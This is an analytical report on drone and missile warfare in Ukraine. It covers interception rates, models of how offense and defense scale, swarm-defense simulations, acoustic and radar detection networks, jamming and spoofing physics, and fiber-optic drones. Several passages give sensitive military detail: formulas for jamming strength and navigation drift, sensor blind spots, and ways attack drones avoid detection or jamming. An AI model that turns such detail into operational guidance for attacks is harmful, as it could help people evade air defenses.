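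Ukraine's defense against ballistic missiles shows clearer evidence of exhaustion. Its interception rate for them fell from 40% in January to 30% in February, and Welsch attributes the low rate to a chronic shortage of interceptors for the US-made Patriot system. Russia fired 76 of these missiles in January and 118 in February, so the rates imply that Ukraine stopped about 30 and then about 35. The number stopped barely changed while launches rose by more than half. A fixed supply of interceptors would produce this pattern, but a limit on how many missiles the batteries can engage at once could produce it too. The figures are also rough, since Welsch's totals leave 122 missiles of all kinds that got through in February, while his separate rates for cruise and ballistic missiles imply about 145. Ukraine's interception rate for drones rose from 83% to 87% in the same month, so a country can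 run short against one kind of weapon while it still has capacity to spare against another.

### When both sides add forces

The capacity model keeps the defense fixed while the attack grows. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examine what happens when both grow together. They model the attacker's expected success as a function of each side's investment, then increase both investments while keeping their ratio constant. They call the scaling offensive if the attacker's expected success rises and defensive if it falls.

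In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion, enlarging both armies favors the attacker at first (offensive scaling) and the defender later (defensive scaling). While the armies are too small for the defender to cover the whole border, extra troops mainly help the attacker push through the gaps. Further growth lets the defender close them. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany bypassed through Belgium in 1940. Cost was a significant reason France did not extend the line, so they think it plausible that the defender would have fared better if both sides had had twice the resources.

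They list four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern:

- A defender who fully covers a point can stop almost any attack there.
- With enough resources, the defender can fully cover every point.
- With fewer resources, the defender leaves gaps that the attacker can exploit.
- The attack fails overall if it fails at every point, but one breakthrough is enough for some success.

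Garfinkel and Dafoe call the second condition "defensive saturation", meaning that the defender has filled every gap. This is nearly the reverse of drones saturating a defense.

They doubt that missile defense meets this condition. Their example is a warship that protects itself with interceptor missiles. If the attacker fires *A* missiles and the defender divides *D* interceptors evenly among them, the expected number of hits is

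*Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*),

where *P* is the chance that one interceptor destroys its target and *Q* is the chance that a surviving missile hits the ship. Take *P* as 0.7 and *Q* as 1, with two interceptors for every attacking missile. The ship then takes 0.9 hits on average from 10 missiles and 90 hits from 1,000, although the defender stops 91% of the missiles both times. The attacker gains from larger numbers even though leakage stays at a constant rate and nothing has saturated the defense. To change this, the defender would have to surround the ship with a virtual wall of interceptors, and so many missiles would get in each other's way or destroy one another.

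Defensive drones might do better, because they could coordinate closely, hover in a fixed area, and each stop several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore consider it "plausible but far from certain" that very large numbers would eventually favor the defender, though they expect growing swarms to help attackers first. Ukraine's interceptor drones of 2026 are closer to the interceptor missiles in the formula than to a defensive swarm that can fill the sky around a target, because they usually stop one attacker at most and cannot wait in the air for long.

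The theory treats a conflict as a single round in which both sides use everything they have, so it cannot represent reinforcements, repeated waves or exhaustion. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that adding more rounds would not usually change the basic pattern, but they had not explored this in depth. Their theory also leaves out changes in the weapons themselves. Their shorter article, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), argues that the effects of larger numbers are easier to forecast than the effects of new weapons, because armies work out how to use a new weapon partly by trial and error. In the war in Ukraine, Russia has both increased its launches and replaced many of its drones with faster ones.

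Other writers disagree about whether drones favor the attacker. *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, an article in the journal *Security Studies*, draws on radar engineering and air defense practice to challenge the common view that drones can defeat current air defenses. *Not just drones, but massed swarms of them. Defences can't cope*, an Australian commentary in *The Strategist*, argues that Australia's forces could not withstand saturation attacks on the scale that Ukraine and Israel have faced. It calls interceptor drones the most promising answer, but considers them immature and too limited in range and speed to defend a wide area. The two views conflict less than their titles suggest, because air defense technology may be able to stop drones in principle even if a particular country has far too little of it.

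### Simulated drone attacks

Recent simulations mostly test how a defense should divide its interceptors or weapons among the attackers. *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (Allen, 2026), a study from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, simulated 8 to 12 attacking drones against 10 to 16 interceptor drones protecting four to eight sites. The interceptors flew at 250 to 290 km/h and the attackers at 160 to 200 km/h. Allen compared three ways of assigning targets and counted a defense as successful only if it stopped every attacker.

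With the simplest method, each interceptor chased the nearest attacker. Against drones that made occasional evasive turns, this stopped 80.2% of the attackers but stopped all of them in only 14.6% of the runs. That gap is roughly what one would expect, since ten drones that each have an independent 80% chance of being stopped would all be stopped only 11% of the time. A central planner that tried to assign at least one interceptor to every attacker raised the success rate to 94.6%. A method based on game theory, which assumed the attackers would respond in the best possible way, raised it to 96.8%.

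Allen is confident that the last improvement is real because both methods faced the same 500 randomized attacks, and the statistical analysis gives a 99.9% probability that the game-theoretic method is better. But simply spreading out the interceptors produced most of the total gain. In the capacity model's terms, the simplest method wastes engagements by sending several interceptors after one drone and none after another.

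The 96.8% figure does not predict the result of a real attack. The simulation always had at least as many interceptors as attackers, so it tested coordination rather than saturation. The interceptors always knew where every drone was and could always communicate, and nothing changed altitude. The attackers could not see the interceptors or react to them. Allen also left out attackers faster than the interceptors, because the model could not realistically represent the high-speed head-on or crossing passes needed to stop them.

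*Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (Palmas, 2025) simulates a defense with too few weapons for the number of attackers. Fifty drones attacked three zones of different value inside a box 200 meters square, and four fixed weapons had to turn toward each target, fire and then recharge for half a second. One set of weapons followed a hand-written rule based on each drone's explosive power, its distance from the zones and the zones' value. The other followed software that had learned by trial and error in the same simulation.

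Over 500 simulated attacks, the learned method cut average damage from 52.14% of the possible maximum to 40.70%. Part of the reason is that its weapons spent 67% of the time locked on a target, compared with 53% under the rule. The same four weapons therefore made more engagements, as if *t* had become shorter. However, the drones' flight paths were fixed in advance, so the simulations didn't test the method against an attacker that changed its behavior in response.

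Assuming perfect sensing can make a simulated defense look much stronger than it would be. In *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty*, Pandey and Muniraj (2026) simulated 10 attackers against 6 much faster defenders. Across 5,000 runs with perfect sensing, the defenders stopped 99.9% of the attackers. When the sensors could miss drones or misjudge their positions, the figure fell to 85.6%. In another 100 runs under the researchers' standard conditions, the defenders kept out every attacker in only 23. Six defenders could stop ten attackers because a defender survived each interception and moved on to the next target, which a drone that destroys itself by ramming could not do.

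*Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (Mutzari, Deb and colleagues, 2025) models an attacker who plans around the defense. It uses a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a strategy and the attacker then chooses the best response. The defender's strategy is random, so the attacker may know how likely each area is to have a defender but not where the defenders will be on the day. The paper's algorithm divides a city into neighborhoods, works out what would happen if one attacking drone met one defending drone in each, and uses the results to distribute the defenders. In tests on maps of 80 cities, it gave better protection than simpler rules from earlier research.

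In the model by Mutzari and colleagues, attacking drones can carry several munitions and strike more than once, unlike one-way attack drones. They cannot see the defending drones, and a defender that reaches an attacker's position always destroys it. The mathematical guarantee applies only if a city has more than four times as many neighborhoods as either side has drones and several other conditions hold. It therefore covers small attacks on large cities, where both sides must leave most neighborhoods empty, but not mass attacks. Mutzari and colleagues report that the algorithm also works well when the conditions do not hold.

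All four simulations end after one attack, so they cannot show what happens the next night if the crews are tired or the interceptors have run out.

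## Detecting small, low-flying drones

In Pandey and Muniraj's simulation, a drone is less likely to be detected when it is farther away or when there is more noise around its signal. Real attack drones are hard to detect for both reasons, because they are small and many fly close to the ground.

### Weak echoes, clutter and the horizon

A radar transmits radio pulses and measures the echoes. An echo's delay gives the distance to an object, and the antenna's direction gives the bearing. The pulse spreads out on the way to the object and the echo spreads out on the way back, so the echo's strength falls with the fourth power of the distance. Detection range therefore grows only with the fourth root of the object's radar cross-section, a measure of how much energy it reflects toward the radar. If a drone reflects one hundredth as much as a light aircraft, the same radar detects it at about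 a third of the distance.

Flying low hides a drone behind the curve of the Earth. The distance to the radar horizon is roughly

*d* = 4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂),

where *d* is in kilometers, *h*₁ is the height of the antenna and *h*₂ the altitude of the drone, both in meters. The factor 4.12 allows for the slight bending of radio waves in the atmosphere. Over flat ground, an antenna 10 meters high can detect a drone flying at 100 meters from at most 54 km away, which is about 16 minutes of warning at 200 km/h. At 20 meters the distance shrinks to 31 km and the warning to about nine minutes.

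Low-flying drones can be hard for radar to detect even when they are above the horizon. Anatolii Khrapchynskyi, an aviation expert at a Ukrainian maker of electronic warfare equipment, said in Telegraf's *Шахеди стали літати на рівні багатоповерхівок* (2025) that conventional radars can hardly see a Shahed between 50 and 500 meters. Yet by the formula, a drone at 500 meters is above the horizon once it comes within 105 km. Hills and buildings also block the view, and a beam aimed just above the ground produces unwanted echoes, called clutter, from trees, roofs and vehicles.

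Radars remove most clutter by discarding stationary objects. That leaves cars and birds, and a bird can resemble a small drone in size, speed and echo. Stricter filtering reduces false alarms from birds but also discards some drones. A drone's spinning rotor blades add a distinctive pattern to the echo, but at long range the pattern is often too faint to use.

### What each sensor can and cannot find

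Radar searches the widest area and works at night, but it is expensive and gives away its position. According to UNITED24 Media's *Sky Fortress*, Russia destroyed much of Ukraine's radar capability early in 2022, so Ukrainian engineers turned to sensors that emit no signals.

Cameras are better at identifying an object than at finding it. Suppose a camera has a view 2 degrees wide and 1,920 pixels across. At 5 km, a Shahed with a 2.5-meter wingspan covers about 27 pixels, while a quadcopter 30 cm wide covers three, too few to distinguish it from a bird. The camera also covers only 1/180 of the horizon at a time, so another sensor has to direct it. Infrared cameras detect heat and work in the dark. Fog and low cloud hamper both infrared and visible-light cameras, as well as interceptor pilots. Moskalenko notes that rain can also degrade radar.

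Radio receivers pick up the signals between a drone and its pilot. One portable Ukrainian model, the Chuyka 3.0, intercepts the analog video of FPV drones up to 4 km away and shows it to soldiers, according to UNITED24 Media's *Lithuanian drone unit deploys Ukrainian Chuyka detectors in NATO defense drills*. Soldiers can then see whether the drone is coming for them. The method fails against drones that transmit little or nothing, including fiber-optic drones and most Shaheds. Friendly radios cause false alarms, as they did in the American exercise that Watling and Bronk watched.

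Microphones can pick up the tones of a drone's engine and propeller. A two-bladed propeller turning 100 times a second produces a tone at 200 Hz, called the blade passing frequency, and further tones at multiples of it. Software learns to recognize these patterns from recordings. In *Acoustic Drone Package Delivery Detection*, Marcoux and Grondin (2026) used an array of ground microphones to detect drones smuggling goods into places such as prisons. Their system detected drones with 97% accuracy and, within 150 meters, estimated the blade passing frequency with an average error of 16 Hz. A Shahed's engine is much louder, and its sound carries for kilometers.

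*Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios* (2026) tested detection software on combat recordings of small drones and reported a score of 97.2% for 2,304 nearby or medium-distance flights and 93.8% for 241 distant ones. The score is the probability that the software gives a higher rating to a randomly chosen recording with a drone than to one without, which is different from the share of drones detected. People judged the distances by ear, so the results can't be converted into a detection range in meters.

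Even a low error rate produces many false alarms when acoustic sensors run all day. A sensor that analyzes 8,640 ten-second recordings a day and wrongly reports a drone in 1% of them raises about 86 false alarms. A network of 14,000 such sensors would raise about 1.2 million a day. Requiring neighboring sensors to agree removes most of these, although a loud motorcycle can trigger two sensors at once.

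Test scores can also be too high. *EchoHawk* (2026) warns about leakage between recording sessions. If clips from one session end up in both the training and test data, software can score well by recognizing that session's background noise. The study's simulator makes the task harder by adding ground vehicles whose low tones overlap with those of drones.

| Sensor | Range | Cost | Common false alarms | Drones it misses |
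|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Tens of kilometers for a Shahed | High | Birds, vehicles, ground echoes | Very low or very small drones |
| Cameras and infrared | A few kilometers in clear air | Low for daylight cameras, high for long-range infrared | Birds | Drones in fog or outside the field of view |
| Radio receivers | Up to 4 km for one portable model | Low compared with radar | Friendly transmitters | Drones that send no radio signal |
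| Microphones | 100–150 m for small drones, up to several kilometers for a Shahed | $400–1,000 per sensor | Engines, farm machinery, wind | Drones that are high, distant or gliding |

### Ukraine's Sky Fortress network

Sky Fortress is the acoustic network that covers most of Ukraine. General James Hecker, then commander of US air forces in Europe, said in Defense One's *Ukraine's cheap sensors are helping troops fight off waves of Russian drones* (2024) that two engineers started it with a microphone and a mobile phone on a six-foot pole. Its first purpose, in 2022, was to find low-flying cruise missiles. By July 2024 it had about 9,500 sensors, at $400 to $500 each. A year later UNITED24 Media reported 14,000, at $400 to $1,000 each, and an anonymous engineer on the program said NATO had committed money for another 15,000, partly to replace the oldest.

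At Hecker's prices, Ukraine's 2024 sensors cost less than $5 million in total. In Euromaidan Press' *"It's crazy!" NATO marvels at Ukraine's cheap acoustic sensor system*, Tom Goffus, a NATO assistant secretary-general, said covering all of Ukraine up to an altitude of 1,000 meters cost less than €50 million. His figure may include installation, communications and software. At the prices UNITED24 Media gives, €50 million would buy only about five to thirteen Patriot missiles.

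*A closer look at Lithuania's Sky Fortress acoustic drone detector system* (Kaszeta, 2026) describes sensors mounted on radio towers, telephone poles and similar high points, each with a microphone in a small parabolic dish, a processor and a sound card. Locating a drone requires comparing when its sound reaches several sensors. The difference between two arrival times, multiplied by the speed of sound, gives how much closer the drone is to one sensor than to the other, which places it somewhere along a curve. A third sensor adds another curve, and the drone is near the point where they cross. Repeating the calculation as the drone moves gives its course and speed.

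Zvook, a related Ukrainian network that covers about 5% of the country near the border, uses much the same method. Centrum.cz's *Ukrajinská obrana drony také poslouchá* reports that Zvook's software also estimates altitude. In 2024 Zvook's developers were building a four-microphone unit that would find the direction of a sound to within about 5 degrees, according to Militarnyi's *NATO Shows Interest in Ukrainian Acoustic Detection Networks for Air Defense*. At 5 km, a 5-degree error is about 440 meters sideways, which is accurate enough to send a gun crew to the right area but not to aim the gun.

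Sound is also slow. It takes about 15 seconds to travel 5 km, and in that time a Shahed flying at 200 km/h covers about 800 meters. The software has to correct for this delay, which varies with wind and temperature.

Published ranges for the sensors vary widely. *Есть чему научиться у врага*, an article on the Russian military site Topwar, cites a range of 150 to 450 meters from Zvook's manufacturer and one of up to 5 km for certain targets from The Economist. If 14,000 sensors were spaced evenly across Ukraine's 600,000 square kilometers, they would be about 6.5 km apart, and a drone audible at 5 km would be within range of only about two on average. The network therefore probably depends on denser coverage in some areas and on radar support.

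A central computer combines the acoustic and radar data and sends each drone's projected route to the tablets of mobile fire groups, so a crew can wait ahead of the drone. Hecker said a gunner needed only six hours of training.

He also said that the system had helped Ukraine shoot down 80 of 84 drones in one attack in the spring of 2024. That result reflects the whole defense, including guns and missiles, so it does not isolate the microphones' contribution. Riki Ellison, who heads an American missile defense advocacy group, claimed that Sky Fortress detects most Russian attack drones. UNITED24 Media gave a more useful figure, reporting that Ukraine tracked 20% of incoming targets by sound alone in 2025. Both statements can be true, because radar also detects many of the drones that the microphones pick up. Without the microphones, Ukraine might have missed that 20%.

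All these claims come from people who build, fund or promote such systems. *UAS acoustic sensor systems for artillery and drone threat detection* (2026), a note from NATO's lessons-learned center (JALLC), urges members to adopt acoustic sensors, but it cites the Defense One and UNITED24 Media articles and so adds little independent evidence. Its call for regular live-fire tests is sensible because so little of the evidence is independent.

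### Jet-powered and high-flying drones

Sky Fortress is suited to detecting loud, slow drones at low altitude, which Russia has been moving away from. Ukraine detected 3,000 jet-powered drones in August 2026, twice as many as in July, according to presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov in The Irish Times' *Russia's new jet-powered drones are fuelling anxiety in Ukraine* (2026). These drones can fly higher than the older type and reach speeds of up to about 595 km/h, and some people describe their sound as a quieter whoosh. At that speed, a drone moves 2.4 km while its sound travels 5 km, so the network's estimate of its position depends much more on the correction for this delay.

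In November Beskrestnov added that jet-powered Shaheds can switch off their engines and coast silently to the target (Babel, *"Shaheds" can turn off the jet engine before impact and fly silently*). He denied a rumor that they carry an extra electric motor for this. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, concluded that a silent approach may let the drones avoid detection by some acoustic sensors (Vivdych, 2026, *Silent final approach may let Russian jet drones slip past*).

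These changes have probably weakened the network, but they have not made it useless. Engineers designed it to detect the sound of cruise missiles, which also have jet engines. Drones flying above the 1,000-meter ceiling are easier to detect by radar, since a 10-meter antenna has line of sight to a drone at 2,000 meters from almost 200 km away. Coasting affects only the end of the flight, after other sensors may have tracked the drone for an hour. The loss is most serious for fire groups near the target, which need the drone's exact position in its last few kilometers.

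Ukraine stops a smaller share of jet-powered Shaheds than of other drones, but this gap cannot show how much harder jets are to detect by sound, because it also reflects a shortage of weapons fast enough to catch them. The share of jets tracked by sound alone would be a better measure, but Ukraine does not appear to have published it.

### Merging many reports into one picture

Because every sensor misses some drones, defenders combine data from several sensors. Software first converts the sensors' reports to the same map coordinates and clock. It then groups reports of the same drone and merges them into a track. It predicts where the drone will be next and compares the prediction with new reports. If no new reports arrive, it eventually drops the track.

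To merge two positions, the software gives more weight to the more accurate one. If the errors are independent and have typical sizes σ₁ and σ₂, the best combined estimate has an error of

σ = 1 / √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

Microphones hardly improve the accuracy of a good radar track. Combining an acoustic position estimate with a 400-meter error and a radar estimate with a 100-meter error gives an error of 97 meters. Microphones are useful because they cover places that radar cannot and help identify objects that radar has detected. According to Topwar, a Ukrainian system called Sfera uses radar to detect an object up to 30 km away, microphones to recognize its type, and daylight and thermal cameras to watch it.

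Deciding which reports belong together is harder, especially in a mass attack. After 30 seconds without a report, a drone flying at 200 km/h has moved 1.7 km and one at 595 km/h has moved 5 km. A new report that far away could come from the same drone or another one. A crew may waste an interceptor if the software counts one drone twice, and if it merges two drones into one track, the second may be left with no crew assigned to it. More sensors reduce these mistakes only if their clocks and positions are accurate.

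### The incursion into Poland and Europe's plans

On the night of September 9–10, 2025, an estimated 23 Russian drones entered Polish airspace, and NATO fighters shot down four. Thomas Withington, in the trade journal European Security & Defence (2026), calls this the alliance's first use of force against a Russian military threat. Dutch F-35s and Polish F-16s engaged the drones, supported by an Italian early-warning aircraft. Such aircraft largely solve the horizon problem. From 10,000 meters, one can in principle detect a drone flying at 100 meters from 450 km away. But they are too expensive to keep in the air all the time, and they have to distinguish the drone from the ground below it.

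The allies intercepted only four of the 23 drones, but they may have tracked some of the others and held their fire, so the low interception rate does not measure detection. Lithuania had a clearer detection problem six weeks earlier. On July 28, a drone resembling a Shahed flew in, apparently from Belarus, and police learned of it from eyewitnesses near the border, according to European Pravda's *Lithuania to deploy Ukrainian acoustic drone detection system in 2026* (2025). The drone was last seen near Vilnius, the capital.

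After the Polish incursion, NATO sent more aircraft and air defenses east under Operation Eastern Sentry. The European Union planned a European Drone Defence Initiative, often called the "drone wall", with a network of sensors that all members could share. As of March 2026, it was due to have initial capability by the end of 2026 and be complete a year later. The wider Eastern Flank Watch, which also covers land and sea defenses, was due by the end of 2028. Withington found several basic questions still open, including which sensors the drone wall would use, who would merge the national air pictures and which country would manage an interception.

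Lithuania chose Ukraine's acoustic drone detection system, Sky Fortress. Developers had demonstrated it to 11 NATO countries by July 2024, but Lithuania signed a contract only in the summer of 2026 and announced a pilot version on October 2, as Militarnyi's *Lithuania Deploys Ukrainian SkyFortress Acoustic Drone Detection System* (2026) reports. Bureaucracy and adapting the system to American equipment caused part of the delay. The Lithuanian version uses radio signatures as well as sound. Spain also lent Lithuania a counter-drone system called Crow, which a team of nine operates at the Šiauliai air base, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence. Crow can watch only the airspace around one base, but drones from Belarus can cross anywhere along a border hundreds of kilometers long.

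## Jamming, spoofing and drones that fly without radio

Once defenders have found a drone, they can jam the radio signals it depends on with noise, or spoof them by transmitting false signals that the receiver accepts as genuine. Either method can target the drone's control link or its satellite navigation.

The control link matters most for FPV drones. If it fails, the pilot can no longer steer, and the drone usually crashes or flies on blindly. Most Shahed-type drones have no control link, so Ukrainian electronic warfare units attack their satellite navigation. A jammed Shahed keeps flying on its inertial sensors and slowly drifts off course. A spoofed one can go much farther astray because its autopilot steers by the false position its receiver reports. Spoofing a control link is harder because the defender has to imitate the pilot's transmitter, and encryption usually makes that impractical.

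### Power and distance

Jamming works if the jammer's signal is strong enough at the receiver compared with the real one. A radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. If both transmitters have similar antennas and nothing blocks either signal, the ratio of the two at the drone is

*J*/*S* = (*P*₁ / *P*₂) × (*d*₂ / *d*₁)²,

where *P*₁ is the jammer's power and *d*₁ its distance from the drone, and *P*₂ and *d*₂ are the same for the pilot's transmitter. The table applies this to a drone flying toward a vehicle that carries a jammer, with the pilot 10 km from the vehicle.

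| Distance from drone to vehicle | *J*/*S* with equal power | *J*/*S* with a tenth of the pilot's power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 km | 16 | 1.6 |
| 1 km | 81 | 8 |
| 500 m | 361 | 36 |
| 100 m | 9,801 | 980 |

Even a weak jammer can therefore overpower a distant pilot's signal in the last kilometer or two. Terrain often helps the jammer too, because a diving drone can drop behind a hill, out of the pilot's line of sight, while the jammer still has a clear line to it. The video is less vulnerable to jamming because its receiver is beside the pilot, 10 km from the jammer, so the pilot may still see the target after losing control of the drone.

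Satellite signals are much easier to overpower because GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 km up. With a clear line of sight, a one-watt transmitter 10 km away produces a signal at the drone more than 10,000 times as strong as the satellite's. Receivers can pick a satellite signal out of a good deal of noise, but ordinary ones usually fail at this level.

The jamming also has to last long enough for the drone to drift off course. If its inertial sensors measure acceleration with a constant error of 0.01 m/s², the position error after *t* seconds is ½ × 0.01 × *t*² meters. A Shahed flying at 200 km/h that loses satellite navigation 20 km from its target would then drift for six minutes and miss by about 650 meters. If the jamming covers only the last 2 km, the miss shrinks to about 6 meters, so a jammer beside a power station does little to protect it from a drone that had accurate satellite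 navigation until then. Speed, which helps a drone evade interceptors, also reduces the drift. A jet-powered Shahed flying at 500 km/h would cover the 20 km in 144 seconds and miss by about 100 meters.

### How many drones jamming has stopped

Ukrainian infantry were slow to adopt jammers. Euromaidan Press, citing Senior Lieutenant Ihor Shutyi's public account, reports that his brigade received its first devices around September 2023, and that infantry commanders passed them on to reconnaissance platoons because they "saw no use for them". Attitudes changed that December, when FPV attacks became relentless and 11 drones struck a single position.

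One of the few measurements of how jamming affects FPV drones comes from a former Slovak officer who volunteered on a Ukrainian drone team. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, reports the team's results over six months in the Donbas in 2024 and 2025. The team hit its intended target in 43% of sorties. Russian jamming brought down the drone in 31%. About 3% more failed because Ukrainian units switched on their own jammers without warning, and at least another 3% failed because of interference from other drones.

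The 31% probably understates how much jamming hampered the team, because it leaves out missions the team declined to fly. Including those lowers the success rate from 43% to between 20 and 30%, which implies that the team canceled 43 to 115 missions for every 100 it flew. Jamming, weather and technical faults all caused cancellations, but Jajcay does not say how many were due to jamming. However, commanders sometimes insisted on flights into areas where Russian jammers were almost certainly operating, which raised the 31% figure. Jajcay gives no total number of sorties, and a single team in one of the most heavily contested sectors may not be typical.

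Ukraine's published totals do not give a similar figure for Shahed-type drones, because they combine jammed drones with those shot down. They do allow a rough ceiling for February 2026. Ukraine stopped 87% of the drones launched that month, and interceptor drones accounted for about a third of those stopped, so jamming stopped at most about 58% of all drones launched. The true share must be lower, since guns, missiles and aircraft also stopped some, but the totals do not show how much lower. Axe (2026), in *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force*, says that jamming continued to work against many long-range drones but gives no share.

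The American GMLRS rocket, which combines satellite and inertial navigation, offers some indirect evidence on jamming. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* cites Ukrainian military data, published by RUSI, showing that nearly 70% of these rockets hit their targets in 2022, around 30% in 2023–24 and often only about 8% in 2025. Jamming apparently explains a significant part of the decline, but Russian air defenses also got better at shooting the rockets down.

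### New frequencies, better antennas and relays

The simplest way to evade a jammer is to use a frequency it does not cover. In 2023 most FPV control links used two bands, at 868 and 915 MHz, according to Molloy. By 2025 they ranged from 300–400 MHz up to 1,200 MHz. If a jammer spreads the same power over a band nine times as wide, it has a ninth of the power on each frequency and, by the inverse-square rule, a third of the reach. Defenders can compensate with more jammers, but Molloy finds that coverage along the front still has gaps. Digital radios that hop rapidly between frequencies are even harder to jam, though they were rare in FPV drones when Jajcay wrote in mid-2025.

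Jam-resistant antennas protect satellite navigation by combining the signals from several elements so that reception is weak from the jammer's direction and strong from the satellites'. An antenna with *n* elements can suppress at most *n* − 1 jammers in different directions, so defenders can respond by spreading more jammers over a wider area.

Relays, including Russia's mesh networks, shorten the distance the control signal has to travel. A relay 5 km away delivers a signal 100 times as strong as an operator 50 km away with the same transmitter. If one connection is cut, the signal may still get through if it can take another path. Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian presidential adviser, says Russian forces now use Chinese mesh modems "everywhere", according to UNITED24 Media.

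Axe writes that Russia sped up the change after February 2026, when the satellite internet service Starlink cut off thousands of smuggled and stolen terminals, some of which Russian crews had used to control Gerans. He also says that Russia's heavier one-way attack drones have "mostly" switched to mesh radio. This claim is hard to reconcile with the Ukrainian interception commander's statement in 2026 that controllable Shaheds were still a small share of the total. Axe may be including shorter-range types such as the Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing attack drone.

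### How fiber-optic drones work

A fiber-optic drone carries a spool of glass fiber about as thin as a human hair. The fiber unwinds in flight and settles on the ground. Converters turn electrical signals into light and back, so commands and video can travel through the fiber. A jammer therefore has no radio receiver to overpower.

The video also stays clear behind hills, inside buildings and below ground, where a radio signal would fade. With no radio transmitter to drain its battery, the drone can wait in ambush beside a road for hours. In January and February 2026, Russian crews used such "sleeper" drones against supply roads near Kostyantynivka, according to Ukrainian military sources cited by the Institute for the Study of War.

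Despite these advantages, the fiber reduces payload and maneuverability. The spool weighs more than a kilogram, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), while the common FPV drones that Jajcay describes carry at most 1.5 kg of explosives. A manufacturer has to build a bigger drone, use a smaller warhead or accept a shorter range. The pilot cannot circle a target or double back without risking a tangle, and trees can snag the fiber. Manufacturers must wind the spool evenly, because a kink or too much tension can ruin it. Russia buys its spools ready-wound from China. Most Ukrainian winding machines are homemade, and soldiers complain that quality varies from batch to batch.

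Other drones can cut the fiber by crossing it. Euromaidan Press (2025) reported that most systems therefore had a radio backup by August 2025. A drone that switches to radio can be jammed.

Even so, range has grown quickly. One Ukrainian unit increased its drones' range from 10 km to 25 km. Molloy cites reports of ranges of 40 to 50 km since January 2026, and of Russian efforts to reach 65 km.

### First use and the fighting in Kursk

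Beskrestnov documented a Russian fiber-optic FPV drone on March 7, 2024, and Ukrainians built their own version a week later, according to Molloy. Both sides may have started earlier. Kyiv Post's *Price of Chinese Fiber-Optic Cable Doubles as Russia Doubles Down on Drones* dates the first experimental use to late 2023. One Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that his company had built such a drone in 2022, but that the cable, at $1,000 for 500 meters, made it far too expensive.

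Large-scale use of fiber-optic drones began in August 2024, after Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region. The troops depended on a single supply route from the Ukrainian city of Sumy to the Russian town of Sudzha, and Russia concentrated its new drones there. *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026) examines strike videos that Russian war bloggers published between August 2024 and September 2025. A disproportionate share of the fiber-optic attacks took place in Kursk, which was only a small part of the front. Ukraine lost 25% more vehicles there than Russia did, a ratio Sutea calls unprecedented. Axe adds that Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, damaged or destroyed hundreds of trucks and other vehicles within a few weeks. Ukraine withdrew from Kursk in March 2025.

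Fiber-optic drones very likely made Kursk harder to hold, but this evidence cannot show that they decided the outcome. Bloggers mostly publish successful strikes, and the vehicle losses include some caused by other weapons. Artillery would also have endangered a force with only one supply route. The drones had trouble in Kursk's woods, where pilots had to fly slowly to protect the fiber. One of Molloy's interviewees described a lot of footage of Ukrainian soldiers spotting the drones among the trees and shooting them down with shotguns.

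### Numbers on each side, and use in other wars

The drones then spread along the front. Around the city of Pokrovsk, discarded fiber covered whole areas and got tangled in vehicles' running gear, sometimes stopping them after 100 meters.

In September 2025 the head of a Russian manufacturer claimed that Russia was producing more than 50,000 fiber-optic drones a month, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia doubles fiber-optic drone production in 2025, ISW says*. Trade data make this plausible. Axe cites a Washington Post report that Chinese fiber shipments to Russia rose from about 192,000 km in May 2025 to 528,000 km in August. The August shipments were enough for about 53,000 spools of 10 km or 26,000 of 20 km, if all the fiber went into drones.

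Ukraine's armed forces received 352,000 fiber-optic drones between July 2025 and January 2026, about 59,000 a month, not counting those from volunteers or a reward scheme for successful units. On paper, that matches the Russian claim. But Ukraine's commander-in-chief said in January 2026 that his forces were only "catching up", and soldiers still reported shortages of drones that worked reliably at 15 to 20 km. Defects probably account for part of the gap. A vehicle made three or four supply runs under fire to one crew, and the drones it brought were faulty.

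The share of fiber-optic drones varies greatly by sector. In January 2026, Serhii Melnyk, an analyst at a Ukrainian military center, estimated that they made up no more than 15% of all drones along the front. In August, Axe reported that 60% of Russian FPV drones in certain key sectors were fiber-optic, and wrote that most Russian FPV drones now used fiber. The claim about most Russian FPV drones needs better evidence. According to the same article, Russia launches 10,000 FPV drones a day, or about 300,000 a month. The 50,000 fiber-optic drones claimed in September 2025 would be 17% of that, so production would have had to triple within a year to reach half. The Institute for the Study of War also cited a Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv as saying that some Russian units still relied largely on radio because trained pilots were scarce.

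By August 2025 the Azawad Liberation Front, a rebel group in Mali, was reportedly using fiber-optic FPV drones. Sutea mentions similar reports about militias in Sudan, Mexican cartels and the Chinese military, but doesn't say how many drones they have or how well the drones work. Hezbollah's use of fiber-optic drones is better documented, and it killed Israeli soldiers with them during the 2026 war in Lebanon. In May of that year, the Israeli military said that Hamas was using them in Gaza.

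### Where the fiber comes from

Russia's only optical fiber plant, in Saransk, stopped production after Ukrainian attacks in April and May 2025, and the country has since relied on China for fiber, according to The Insider. Ukrainian manufacturers compete for the same Chinese supply.

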